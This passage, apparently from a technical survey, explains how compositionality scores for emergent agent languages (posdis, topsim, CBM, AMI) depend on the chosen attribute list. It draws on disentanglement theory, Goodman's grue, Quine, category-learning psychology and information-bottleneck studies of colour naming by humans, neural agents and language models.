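In each row of the message table, the five objects share a colour but have different first symbols. For colour 2, these are 2, 1, 0, 4 and 3. Knowing the colour therefore gives no information about the first symbol. Knowing the shape gives none either, and the second symbol is also independent of both attributes. All the mutual informations are 0, so the gap between them is 0 and so is posdis. The codebook in the earlier four-object world also had a posdis of 0, but there the single symbol revealed both attributes completely. Under the new list, the first symbol is u. It shares all of its 2.32 bits with u and none with v, so posdis is 1.

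Residual entropy looks slightly better than posdis under colour and shape because its formula lets us divide the message positions unevenly between the attributes. If we use both positions to read the colour and none to read the shape, the fraction of uncertainty remaining is 0 for colour and 1 for shape, which averages to 0.5.

Topsim is the rank correlation between object distance and message distance over the 300 pairs of different objects. In 100 pairs, the objects share a colour or a shape, but their messages never share a symbol in the same position. In another 100, the messages share a symbol in the same position, but the objects share neither colour nor shape. In the remaining 100, neither the objects nor the messages have anything in common. Similar objects therefore get less similar messages than chance would produce, and topsim is −0.5. Under u and v, the distance between two objects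 always equals the distance between their messages, so topsim is 1.

The −0.5 depends partly on the number of values per attribute. With n values, the same calculation gives −2/(n − 1), which is about −0.07 for 31 values. The score also depends on whether we pair each object with itself. Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, include these self-pairs when they calculate the topsim of random codes. Including them changes our code's score to about −0.25 and raises the average for random two-symbol codes over five values from 0 to a little under 0.2.

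For CBM, suppose each object occurs once and a 3 in the first position counts as a different word from a 3 in the second. Each word then occurs once with every colour and once with every shape. The best matching has ten edges of weight 1, and the normaliser is 25 × 2 = 50, so CBM is 0.2. Under u and v, each word has a partner with which it occurs five times, so the total is 50 and CBM is 1. But Carmeli and colleagues count a symbol as the same word in either position, which leaves only five words for ten concepts, so CBM cannot exceed 0.5 even under u and v. Bosdis stays at 0 for a related reason, because a 3 can mean either u = 3 or v = 3.

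AMI stays at 1, as it does whenever the new labels still describe the objects completely. The sample has to contain each object more than once, because with 25 unique messages and 25 unique labels the AMI formula gives 0 divided by 0. Tree reconstruction error is also less sensitive to re-description than most scores, as Korbak and colleagues found with codes of this kind.

We could equally well have started with u and v as the attributes. The ordinary colour-then-shape language has a posdis of 1 under colour and shape, but under u and v its posdis is 0 and its topsim is −0.5. Each language is "entangled" when scored under the other's attribute list.

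A better attribute list does not always maximise every score. Korbak and colleagues also describe a rotated language, which uses the difference and the sum of the two numbers without wrapping them round the circle. It works for even numbers of values too, although with five colours and five shapes each position needs nine symbols. Its posdis is 0 and its topsim is −0.35 under colour and shape. If we score it against the unwrapped difference and sum, topsim and CBM (by position) both reach 1, but posdis reaches only 0.55. This is because the new attributes are no longer independent. For example, a difference of 4 occurs only with a sum of 4. Each symbol therefore carries some information about the other attribute, which lowers posdis even though the symbols match their own attributes perfectly.

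### When the task favours one list

The wrapped code comes from *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020), in which Kharitonov and Baroni tested whether a language that mixes its attributes is harder for a receiver to learn. To control the language completely, they wrote the sender by hand and trained only the receiver. Objects had two attributes with 31 values each, for a total of 961 objects, and a random fifth of these were used to test generalization.

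One sender transmitted the two original values, and the other transmitted their difference and sum. Some receivers had to output the original values, some the difference and sum, and some another pair of values calculated from the original ones. Each receiver was either an LSTM or a GRU, two kinds of neural network that read a message one symbol at a time. The results below are averages over 20 training runs, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

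| Message contains | Receiver must output | Test accuracy (LSTM / GRU) | Epochs until perfect on training data (LSTM / GRU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | Original values | 0.97 / 0.97 | 5.3 / 5.6 |
| Difference and sum | Original values | 0.08 / 0.10 | 20.1 / 37.2 |
| Original values | Difference and sum | 0.06 / 0.06 | 20.1 / 57.4 |
| Difference and sum | Difference and sum | 0.97 / 0.97 | 5.5 / 5.7 |
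| Original values | Another calculated pair | 0.00 / 0.00 | 30.0 / 94.0 |
| Difference and sum | Another calculated pair | 0.00 / 0.00 | 26.6 / 91.5 |

How hard each language was to learn depended on whether the message and the task used the same attributes. When they did, the receiver only had to learn what each symbol stood for, and it could apply this to new combinations. When they used different attributes, the receiver had to combine the two symbols by circular arithmetic. Receivers eventually fitted their training examples in this case, but they did not learn the general rule.

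In a second experiment, the attributes were the coordinates of points inside a circle. One sender transmitted each point's position on an ordinary grid of 100 by 100 cells. The other first rotated the plane by 45 degrees, so that each symbol depended equally on both coordinates. An LSTM had to recover the original coordinates from the messages. This time the rotation made little difference to learning speed or to the error on new points. Kharitonov and Baroni had expected this, because the last layer of a typical network computes weighted sums, and a rotation is also a set of weighted sums.

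Two lists can be mathematically interchangeable and still differ for a particular receiver with a particular task. If the receiver has to report colour and shape, a low posdis under those attributes can predict that a new receiver will have trouble learning the language. Chaabouni and colleagues found this in trained languages too. They kept the senders fixed, trained new receivers to reconstruct the attributes, and compared the results with the languages' posdis scores. In the setting they studied most closely, with two attributes of 100 values each, posdis had a rank correlation of 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with accuracy on new combinations when the new receivers had the same design as the originals. The correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.50 when the new receiver was a feed-forward network, which takes in the whole message at once.

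A low score under the task's own list still does not show that the original agents generalize badly. In the same setting, Chaabouni and colleagues found languages that reached over 98% accuracy on new combinations, with posdis ranging from 0.02 to 0.72. The original receivers learned together with their senders, whereas Kharitonov and Baroni gave a finished code to a new receiver, which may explain part of the difference. Their code is also an extreme case, because a single symbol reveals nothing about either original attribute.

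Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers might give up compositionality as a goal and instead study the properties they want, such as fast learning and generalization. Researchers who still need a meaning score should include the attributes that the receiver must output among the lists they use for scoring, and should justify each score under any other list.

### Why data alone cannot choose the list

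If an algorithm could find the "real" attributes in the data, the experimenter might not have to choose them. Researchers in a neighbouring field have tried to do this for years by training networks to learn disentangled representations, in which each number represents one underlying factor, such as the position or colour of an object in a picture. In the unsupervised version of the problem, the network gets pictures without labels.

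Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more independent factors with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, that satisfy two conditions:

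$$\frac{\partial f_i(t)}{\partial t_j}\neq 0\ \text{ almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

$$P(z\le t)=P(f(z)\le t)\ \text{ for all } t$$

Under the first condition, a small change in any old factor changes every new factor, so the two sets are completely mixed. Under the second, the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. The simplest example is a pair of independent factors that both follow the same bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree rotation. The rotated axes are the difference and the sum of the original factors, up to a constant. Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers distributions that change under rotation, such as uniform ones, where the functions f are less obvious.

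Suppose a program draws pictures from z. We can write another program that starts from f(z), undoes f, and draws the same pictures. The two programs produce identical collections of pictures, so an algorithm given only the pictures cannot determine which program drew them. If the algorithm's representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z).

Kuciński and colleagues apply the argument to signaling games. If all objects are equally common, exchanging their descriptions one-to-one leaves the frequencies unchanged. In our example, each combination of colour and shape occurs once, and so does each combination of u and v, so counting the objects gives no reason to prefer either list. (If some colours were more common than others, the frequencies would rule out some re-descriptions.) They conclude that a language is compositional only with respect to a stated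 set of features. In their four-object example, one symbol gives the shape, and the other has one value for the red square and the green circle and a second value for the red circle and the green square. The language looks irregular to anyone who expects the other symbol to give the colour.

The theorem concerns arbitrary models of data with independent factors. Real images may have a structure that a suitable method can exploit, so the theorem does not show that every method must fail on them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer treatment of the same result, explains that we need assumptions about the model so that training settles on a particular solution, and also assumptions about the data for that solution to be correct.

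Experiments by Locatello and colleagues suggest that the methods of the time did not reliably supply such assumptions. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

### What can favour one list

Agents in a signaling game have a reward as well as a collection of unlabelled pictures, and Kuciński and colleagues proved that a reward can single out an attribute list if the channel between the agents is noisy. Their theorem assumes that the message has one symbol for each attribute, that there are as many symbols as values, and that the receiver decodes each message by inverting the sender's code. With probability ε, the channel replaces a symbol with a random different one. The penalty grows with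 the number of attributes the receiver gets wrong. If ε is below (n − 1)/n for n values, the codes with the lowest expected penalty are exactly those in which each symbol stands for one attribute on the task's list.

The 25-object code shows why. In the colour-then-shape language, a corrupted colour symbol makes only the colour wrong, so the receiver gets 2ε attributes wrong on average. In the code built from differences and sums, the receiver needs both symbols to work out either attribute. If only one symbol is corrupted, both attributes are wrong, and the average over all messages is 4ε − 2.5ε². At a noise level of 10%, that is 0.375 wrong attributes per message instead of 0.2. The two averages become equal at ε = 0.8, which is the limit in the theorem. If the penalty counted errors in u and v instead of colour and shape, the ranking of the two languages would reverse.

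Kuciński and colleagues then trained networks on pictures of objects with four colours and four shapes. Raising the noise level from zero to 0.10 increased the average topsim from 0.79 to 0.87 but lowered accuracy from 0.97 to 0.89. In another experiment, they randomly shuffled the 16 combinations of colour and shape and made the receiver report these new, meaningless attributes. At the same noise level, the languages' topsim with the new attributes was 0.85, almost as high as it had been with colour and shape. A researcher who had scored these languages only against colour and shape would have missed this structure.

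In the runs without noise, topsim was 0.59 for the shuffled attributes and 0.79 for colour and shape, while posdis was 0.24 and 0.57 respectively. Accuracy was 0.97 in both cases. The reward favoured neither list, so the difference probably came from the pictures and the sender's image-processing layers, which make colour and shape easier to separate than arbitrary mixtures of the two. The input can favour a different list from the one the task favours.

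A record of many changes to objects would also give us a reason to prefer colour and shape to u and v. For example, repainting an object changes its colour but not its shape, while both u and v change. This idea underlies many results on identifiability, the question of whether data and assumptions together determine the factors, usually up to their order and a rescaling of each one. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) reviews methods that use interventions (deliberate changes to some factors), as well as pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention. Such information acts as partial supervision, even though nobody labels the factors.

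Recent work needs less help from the experimenter. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that the number of interventions need only grow logarithmically with the size of the problem. Each intervention may affect several factors at once, and the algorithm need not be told which. The guarantees also hold for finite samples, whereas many earlier theorems assume unlimited data. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) requires no interventions on single factors, as long as the causal mechanisms behind the data vary enough between environments. The survey in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) shows that such results depend on a particular model and source of variation.

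An algorithm can sometimes identify the underlying factors without interventions or labels. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) considers continuous factors whose probability density jumps suddenly at fixed values of each factor. These jumps form a grid, which a smooth distortion of the data can bend but not erase. An algorithm that straightens the grid can recover the cell each observation came from, up to the order and direction of the factors. The factors need not be independent, which suits real data, where bananas tend to be yellow and cows tend to stand on grass. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) turns the theory into a training criterion. The 2023 theorem does not cover factors that are discrete to begin with, so we cannot use it to choose between the colour-and-shape list and the u-and-v list for our 25-object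 world.

All these methods are for recovering the factors that produced the observations. In an artificial world, the experimenter already knows one such set of factors. The agents may still divide the objects differently if their reward or channel makes that useful, as they did with the shuffled attributes. Identifiability results can therefore help justify a list as a description of the world, but we have to examine the messages to tell whether the agents use it.

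### Re-scoring a protocol under several lists

The following procedure works for any protocol with a complete description of each situation:

1. Save the message for every situation, with several occurrences of each if the sender's choices vary. Keep the original description next to it.
2. Write down the alternative lists before looking at the messages. Include the attributes that the receiver must output and the attributes in the sender's input, if these differ. Then add some simple combinations, such as sums, differences, or "same" and "different".
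3. Check that each list gives every object its own description. For an even number of values, the difference and sum fail this check, but one original attribute together with the sum passes it.
4. Compute every score under every list. Keep the other choices fixed, such as whether a symbol counts separately in each position and whether topsim includes self-pairs. Recompute the distances between objects for topsim.
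5. Use AMI with whole-object labels as a control. It should be identical under all the lists, and if it isn't, one of them is not a true re-description or the code has a bug.
6. Shuffle the messages among the objects, for example 1,000 times, and score each shuffled version under all the lists. Compare the best real score with the best score from each shuffle, because trying more lists also gives chance more opportunities.
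7. Report the score under each list, the range, the results of the shuffles, and which list the reward used.

For attributes with five values, there is a convenient family of lists to try. Besides c and s, we can form c + s, c + 2s, c + 3s and c + 4s, all mod 5. The last of these is the same as c − s. Any two of the six attributes identify every object, which makes 15 lists. The code from the start of this section gets the following scores:

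| Attributes on the list | Number of lists | Posdis | Topsim | CBM by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u or v, with one other attribute | 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Neither u nor v | 6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Colour and shape are in the bottom row. A fair report would give a posdis of 0 under colour and shape, a median of 0.5 over the 15 lists, and a maximum of 1 under u and v. The colour-then-shape language has the same range and median, with its maximum at colour and shape. We can therefore infer from the range that a language is regular under some list in the family, but we must name the list to know what the symbols stand for.

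The family has to be small, or at least fixed in advance. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to describe 25 objects by two attributes of five values, not counting changes to the names of the values or the order of the attributes. Any code that gives each object its own two-symbol message, even a random one, scores perfectly under one of them, because we can define the attributes as "the first symbol" and "the second symbol". But the chance that a random code scores perfectly under one of the 15 lists above is about 3 in 10²⁰, so a perfect score there is strong evidence of structure.

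The experimenter also chooses how to number the colours and shapes, since nothing about red makes it 0. Trying every numbering would expand the family to at most 216,000 lists, still a tiny share of all possible lists, but the shuffled versions must then go through the same search. If a researcher thinks of a list only after studying the messages, it is safer to work out the rule on half of the objects and score it on the rest. Unlike a list copied from the messages, a rule such as "colour minus shape" makes predictions about objects nobody has examined yet.

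*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) reports permutation tests for several measures of this kind on two collections of object images. It also criticises those measures for assuming that each meaning sits in a single position of the message, which is too narrow when there are far more possible messages than situations. Re-scoring the messages under another attribute list does not remove that assumption. If a language spreads each attribute over several positions, posdis may remain low under every list in the family, and the researcher will also have to change the composition rule.

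## Choosing an attribute list and defending the choice

A researcher who re-scores a protocol under several attribute lists still has to decide which lists to include and which to report first. The objects and messages do not settle this, but reasons could come from the task, the input, the people who will use the score, or perhaps the structure of the world. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the structure of the world can justify such a choice, mostly using the invented word "grue".

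### Grue and bleen

Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations thus seem to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after t will be green and the prediction that they will be grue, which would make them blue. Nobody believes the second prediction, and Goodman wanted to know what is wrong with it. The encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry* draws the general lesson that whether an inductive argument is compelling depends on the predicates we choose for it.

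The first of three complaints about "grue" that Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sets out is that its definition refers to a time. Goodman had an answer to this. Call a thing bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. The two vocabularies then describe the same things as follows:

| Thing | Our word | The other word |
|---|---|---|
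| Green, examined before t | green | grue |
| Blue, examined before t | blue | bleen |
| Green, not examined before t | green | bleen |
| Blue, not examined before t | blue | grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". To this person, our words are the ones that refer to a date. The two codes for colours and shapes in the previous section have the same symmetry.

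The codes for colours and shapes covered a closed set of 25 objects, all of which we could score. Grue and green, by contrast, agree on everything examined before time t and differ only afterwards, so a list with "green" and a list with "grue" give identical scores on any sample collected before t. A perfect score for "green" is evidence about the situations in the sample, and extending it to new situations requires a further assumption about how the sender will behave in them.

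Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have often used successfully in past predictions, such as "green", over those with no such record, such as "grue". This is a reasonable defence of colour and shape for a human reader, but it is weaker as a claim about the agents, because their only record is their own training.

Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, objects that Goodman's argument needs a perfect symmetry between grue and green. We could make the symmetry perfect by rewriting all of science in terms like grue, but then the two versions might just be different notations for the same facts. In ordinary cases, some facts break the symmetry, and a good account of induction can use them.

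Norton's reply gives a useful standard for attribute lists. A researcher who prefers one list over others should be able to name the fact that favours it, such as the receiver's reward or noise in the channel.

### Gavagai

W. V. Quine described a different problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is learning an unknown language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word may mean "rabbit", but it may also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so pointing can't distinguish them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same". Quine argued that the linguist can always keep a different translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of "same" to fit.

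Unlike green and grue, these meanings always apply to the same situations, even in the future. Any score we calculate by counting which messages occur in which situations will therefore be the same for all of them. This matters little in a signaling game, where the receiver picks the right picture whichever translation we prefer.

A milder version of the problem does cause harm, because attributes that could vary independently may happen to coincide in an experiment. Portelance, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency*, trained agents on computer-generated pictures of 320 kinds of object, which combined ten shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes. When both agents saw the same picture of the target, they tended to communicate its position in the image rather than its colour or shape, because position varies continuously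 and so distinguishes pictures better. The researchers prevented this by showing the two agents the same object from different viewpoints.

They also used the distractors to control which attributes the agents needed. In a "shape game", all three distractors had the same colour, material and size as the target, so a sender could succeed only by conveying something about shape. To choose between two lists that fit a protocol equally well, we can similarly find or construct situations in which an attribute from one list changes while the competing attribute from the other stays the same, and see which one the messages change with.

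### Natural properties, natural kinds and convex regions

David Lewis, whose signaling game the agents play, thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that things which share a natural property really resemble each other, and that their causal powers depend on such properties. A few properties of basic physics, such as mass and charge, may be perfectly natural. The shorter the definition of any other property in terms of these, the more natural it is. Green would have a long definition, and grue a longer one, since it is defined using green, blue and a date. On this view, a speaker who treats "grue" as basic is mistaken about the world, even if the dictionaries are symmetrical.

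Lewis's view is less helpful for choosing an attribute list. We have no procedure for measuring naturalness, and a world of 25 numbered objects has no physics on which to base a judgement. Images do have physical properties, but the average brightness of an image patch is probably easier to define in physical terms than "dog". By Lewis's standard, agents that compare brightness might therefore have a more natural list than the researcher.

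Quine's later essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) argues that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection shaped it because creatures that generalized badly tended to die before they had offspring. Science then revises this sense of similarity, for example by grouping whales with mammals rather than fish. This account explains why human attributes work well for human purposes. For neural networks, training takes the place of natural selection, so the account supports using human attributes only where the training task rewards the same distinctions.

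Peter Gärdenfors proposed a more testable criterion in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He defines a natural property as a convex region of a space in which distance represents dissimilarity. If two colours are both green, for example, every colour on the line between them is also green. Grue fails because it depends on time as well as colour, and the things it covers jump from one part of colour space to another.

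One way to get convex categories is to store a typical example of each and assign every new case to the nearest example. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2019) demonstrates this with ten agents that begin without words or categories. When the speaker has no category that picks out the object it has to name, it stores the object's colour as a new category and invents a word for it. After a successful exchange, both agents shift the categories they used.

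For a word w, we can measure convexity as

$$\text{convexity}(w)=\frac{|w|}{|\text{ConvexHull}(w)|}$$

The ratio is the number of colours that w covers divided by the number of colours in the smallest convex region that contains them. It equals 1 if the category has no gaps or dents.

Convexity depends on the space in which we measure it, so we have to choose the space first. Even then, requiring convexity limits the possible categories but does not determine the attributes. A convex region stays convex if we rotate or stretch the axes, so we cannot use convexity to decide whether to describe points by their two original coordinates or by the sum and difference of those coordinates.

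### Could a protocol be untranslatable?

If no standard picks out one correct list, agents might use a set of concepts that has nothing in common with ours. Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that this idea, taken to the extreme, makes no sense. For Davidson, having a conceptual scheme means having a language, so a wholly different scheme would be a language we could not translate at all. But our evidence that some behaviour is speech comes from interpreting it. We work out what speakers mean and believe at the same time, and we can do this only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. If every attempt at interpretation failed, we would have no reason to think they were speaking, and if only some failed, we could always explain the failure by a difference in beliefs rather than concepts.

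Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not understand general relativity, and that there may be concepts as far beyond us as relativity is beyond them. Signaling games suggest another objection. An experimenter can shuffle the messages and see whether the receiver's success falls to chance. If it does, the experimenter knows, without translating the messages, that they carry information the receiver uses. Davidson could answer that such signals are not a language, because the agents have no beliefs to interpret.

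Most experiments use worlds so small that no symbol is completely untranslatable. If there are 25 objects, we can translate any symbol by listing the objects the sender uses it for. The list may be too long or irregular to be useful, but that is a practical difficulty and a matter of degree.

A language can also be strange yet easy to translate. Eli Hirsch's *Dividing Reality* (1993) describes a language that has no words for "green" and "circular" but has "gricular", which means "green or circular". Its speakers can state every fact we can, so Davidson's argument does not rule out such a language. Hirsch asks what, if anything, makes our way of dividing things more reasonable than theirs, and shows how hard it is to defend an answer.

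We can build a language of this kind for the four objects in the first section. The sender answers three yes-or-no questions:

| Object | Red or a circle? | Red or a square? | Blue or a circle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | yes | yes | yes |
| red square | yes | yes | no |
| blue circle | yes | no | yes |
| blue square | no | yes | yes |

An object is red if the first two answers are yes, and it is a circle if the first and third are yes. A person could learn this rule quickly. But each answer has the same mutual information with colour as with shape (0.31 bits), so the language's posdis is 0.

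Matti Eklund's *Alien Structure* (2024) considers more radical differences. Hirsch's speakers still apply predicates to objects, whereas Eklund asks whether a language could lack anything like names and predicates, and whether such a language might describe reality better than ours. A protocol with this kind of structure would score low under every attribute list, because every such list describes objects by their properties. Trying more lists therefore cannot rule out that a low-scoring protocol has such a structure.

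### Which descriptions people find natural

For some purposes, it is enough to know which attributes people find natural, whether or not those attributes are natural in themselves. Psychologists have studied what people find natural with experiments on sorting and learning.

Garner and Felfoldy (1970), in *Integrality of Stimulus Dimensions in Various Types of Information Processing*, asked people to sort cards into two piles by one attribute as fast as they could. A second attribute stayed constant, varied together with the first, or varied independently of it. When the attributes were the size of a circle and the angle of a line inside it, the second attribute made little difference to sorting speed. Psychologists call such attributes separable. With the lightness and saturation of a single colour chip, people sorted faster when the attributes varied together and slower when they varied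 independently. These attributes are integral, meaning people tend to perceive them as a whole.

Robert Nosofsky's model of categorization (1986) expresses the difference mathematically. The distance between objects i and j is

$$d_{ij}=\Big(\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|^{\,r}\Big)^{1/r}$$

Here x_ik is the value of object i on attribute k, and w_k is the attention a person gives to that attribute. Similarity falls exponentially with distance, and the probability that a person puts an object in a category depends on the object's total similarity to the known members. Separable attributes usually fit best with r = 1, which adds up the differences. Integral attributes fit best with r = 2, which gives the straight-line distance.

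Suppose two objects differ by 1 on each of two attributes, and both attributes have an attention weight of 1. The distance between the objects is 2 if r = 1 and about 1.41 if r = 2. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the objects differ by about 1.41 on one new attribute and by 0 on the other, so the distance is about 1.41 for both values of r. Rotation therefore changes how similar the objects are when the attributes are separable (r = 1), and people's similarity judgments support the original axes. It doesn't change similarity when the attributes are integral (r = 2), as lightness and saturation are, so these judgments give us little reason to prefer that pair to a rotated one.

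Category learning provides a second kind of evidence. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) had people divide eight objects, which varied in three two-valued attributes, into two groups of four. Dividing them by one attribute was easiest. The next easiest was dividing them by whether two attributes matched, for example black triangles and white squares in one group and white triangles and black squares in the other. Membership in either group is a "same or different" attribute, as grue is for colour and date. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996) repeated the experiment with colours that varied in hue, lightness and saturation, which are integral attributes. The matching rule lost its advantage over the more irregular divisions.

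*Human Category Learning* (Ashby and Maddox, 2005) reviews experiments that compare rule-based categories with diagonal ones. A typical experiment uses patches of stripes that vary in thickness and tilt. In the rule-based version, thick stripes belong to one category and thin stripes to the other. The diagonal version rotates these categories by 45 degrees in the space of thickness and tilt, so that membership depends on both together and no simple verbal rule describes it. The two versions would be equally hard for an ideal classifier, but people learn the rule-based one faster.

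Other experiments show that learning the diagonal version depends on feedback. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003) found that delaying feedback by 2.5 seconds or more made diagonal categories harder to learn but had little effect on rule-based ones. When Ashby, Queller and Berretty (1999) gave no feedback, people sorted by a single attribute even when the correct boundary was diagonal. Pigeons, however, learned both versions equally fast in an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2011). Ashby and Maddox attribute the human results to two separate learning systems. Other psychologists dispute this, but people find the diagonal version harder whether or not that explanation is correct.

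The advantage of the original axes therefore seems to come from the learner rather than the problem. A 45-degree rotation also had almost no effect on Kharitonov and Baroni's neural networks, though their task was different. A list of separable attributes is a good choice for predicting what people will find easy to describe. People can still learn diagonal categories with enough immediate feedback, so a low score under such a list does not show that a protocol is unintelligible.

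What people find natural also depends on the kind of thing being named. Portelance and colleagues note that at about age two, children begin to assume that a new word for an object refers to its shape, but that people do not necessarily assume this for foods or substances.

### Colour names without a reference language

Colour is a good test of these ideas because languages divide it differently. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialized societies name 330 colour chips. Some of the languages have only three basic colour terms, and many have one word for both green and blue. If we calculated CBM with English colour words as the attribute list, that word would count as ambiguous, and the language would score lower for differing from English.

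Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, describe a way to grade colour systems without the labels of any one language. It works as follows:

1. Place the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space designed so that distances approximate how different colours look to people.
2. Represent what a speaker has in mind on seeing chip c as a bell-shaped distribution around c. Its width σ expresses uncertainty about the exact colour: $m_c(u)\propto \exp(-\lVert u-c\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$.
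3. Record q(w|c), the probability that a speaker uses word w for chip c.
4. Calculate the complexity of the system, I(M;W), which is the amount of information the words carry about the speaker's meaning M.
5. Calculate its accuracy, I(W;U), which is the amount of information the words carry about the colour U.

A good system has high accuracy for its complexity. The information bottleneck expresses this as a quantity to minimize:

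$$F_\beta[q]=I_q(M;W)-\beta\,I_q(W;U)$$

The number β sets how much accuracy is worth compared with simplicity. For each β there is a lowest possible value F*_β, and together the optimal systems form a curve that no real system can cross. The efficiency loss of a system is its smallest distance from this limit:

$$\varepsilon=\min_\beta \frac{1}{\beta}\big(F_\beta[q]-F^*_\beta\big)$$

In a small example, there are four equally common colours, two greens and two blues. A speaker who sees one of them has it in mind with probability 3/4 and the other colour of the same pair with probability 1/4.

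| System | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the greens, one for the blues | 1 | 1 |
| Two words, each for one green and one blue | 1 | 0.19 |
| A word for each colour | 2 | 1.19 |

The two systems with two words are equally complex, but the one that groups similar colours is much more accurate. Going from two words to four adds one bit of complexity and only 0.19 bits of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if β is above about 5.3. We have not used English or any other language as a standard, but we did have to decide which colours are similar. If each green looked more like one of the blues, the accuracy ranking of the two-word systems would reverse.

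Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the surveyed languages and American English are close to the limit, with an average efficiency loss of 0.18. Under an older criterion, which measures complexity by the number of common colour terms, the loss was 0.70. They also compared each language with the corresponding optimal system, using a distance (gNID) that is 0 when two systems divide the colours identically. The average distance was 0.18, against 0.47 for the older criterion. All these figures are for languages that the researchers left out when they estimated how often people need to talk about each colour.

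### How artificial agents score

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) had two networks play a signaling game with the same 330 chips. The sender saw one chip and chose one of 1,024 words, and the receiver had to pick that chip over a single distractor. The researchers varied how different the two chips had to be and analysed 60 successful games. The agents' colour systems were about as close to the limit as human languages and had a similar range of complexity. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) also obtained near-optimal systems with a different game.

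These systems seem to have been simple because the agents had to use discrete symbols. When the researchers made the channel smoother during training, the systems became more complex and eventually less efficient. The simplicity did not come from the game being easy. With a medium difference between chips, the most successful pair had a complexity of 2.68 bits and chose correctly 98.8% of the time. A clustering algorithm could produce a system that always succeeded, but only with a complexity of at least 3.75 bits.

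An efficient system may divide colours in a way that no human language does. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial systems by choosing random typical colours and giving each word a bell-shaped region around one of them. These systems tended to be more efficient than human ones, and this was also true of the 38% that clearly differed from every language in the survey. A good score on the information bottleneck is therefore evidence that a system is orderly, but not that its categories are like human ones.

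Carlsson and colleagues also tested convexity by dividing the chips by hue alone, ignoring lightness. The resulting categories were highly convex and easy for a network to learn, but they did not resemble those of any human language and were not especially efficient. So convexity is not sufficient for human-like colour categories, though it may be necessary.

The researchers got more human-like results by having each generation of agents learn from the previous generation's examples and then play the game. When they started from the efficient but unfamiliar systems, this reduced the average distance to the nearest human language from 0.38 to 0.25. Learning without the game tended to make systems too simple, and the game without repeated learning made them too complex.

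In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents on accuracy and complexity as well as success at the game. The average distance between human languages and the nearest agent system was 0.15, compared with 0.42 for agents that used the usual one-symbol messages and were rewarded only for success. The efficiency loss was 0.02 for the first group and 0.06 for the second, but this score partly measures how well the training worked, because the first group was trained to optimize something very close to it.

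Human-like categories may also disappear during a game. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, first trained agents on English colour names and then had them play a game with three colours. Accuracy rose from 87% to 94%, but average convexity fell from 0.60 to 0.24, below the human players' 0.32. When each speaker played with 30 listeners instead of one, the agents' categories became more regular but less English. Convexity rose to 0.31, close to the human value, while the typical colours of the words moved even further from those of the human players, from a distance of 39.7 to 49.2.

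The method also works for language models, which learn their colour words from people. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models to name the 330 chips in English. Larger, instruction-tuned models were generally closer to English and more efficient. Two models, Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, produced systems unlike English but similar to other languages in the survey. Comparing the models only with English would have missed this similarity. They then gave the models random systems of invented words and passed them through several generations of learning. The systems became more efficient, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of complexity found in human languages.

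### What the measure takes for granted

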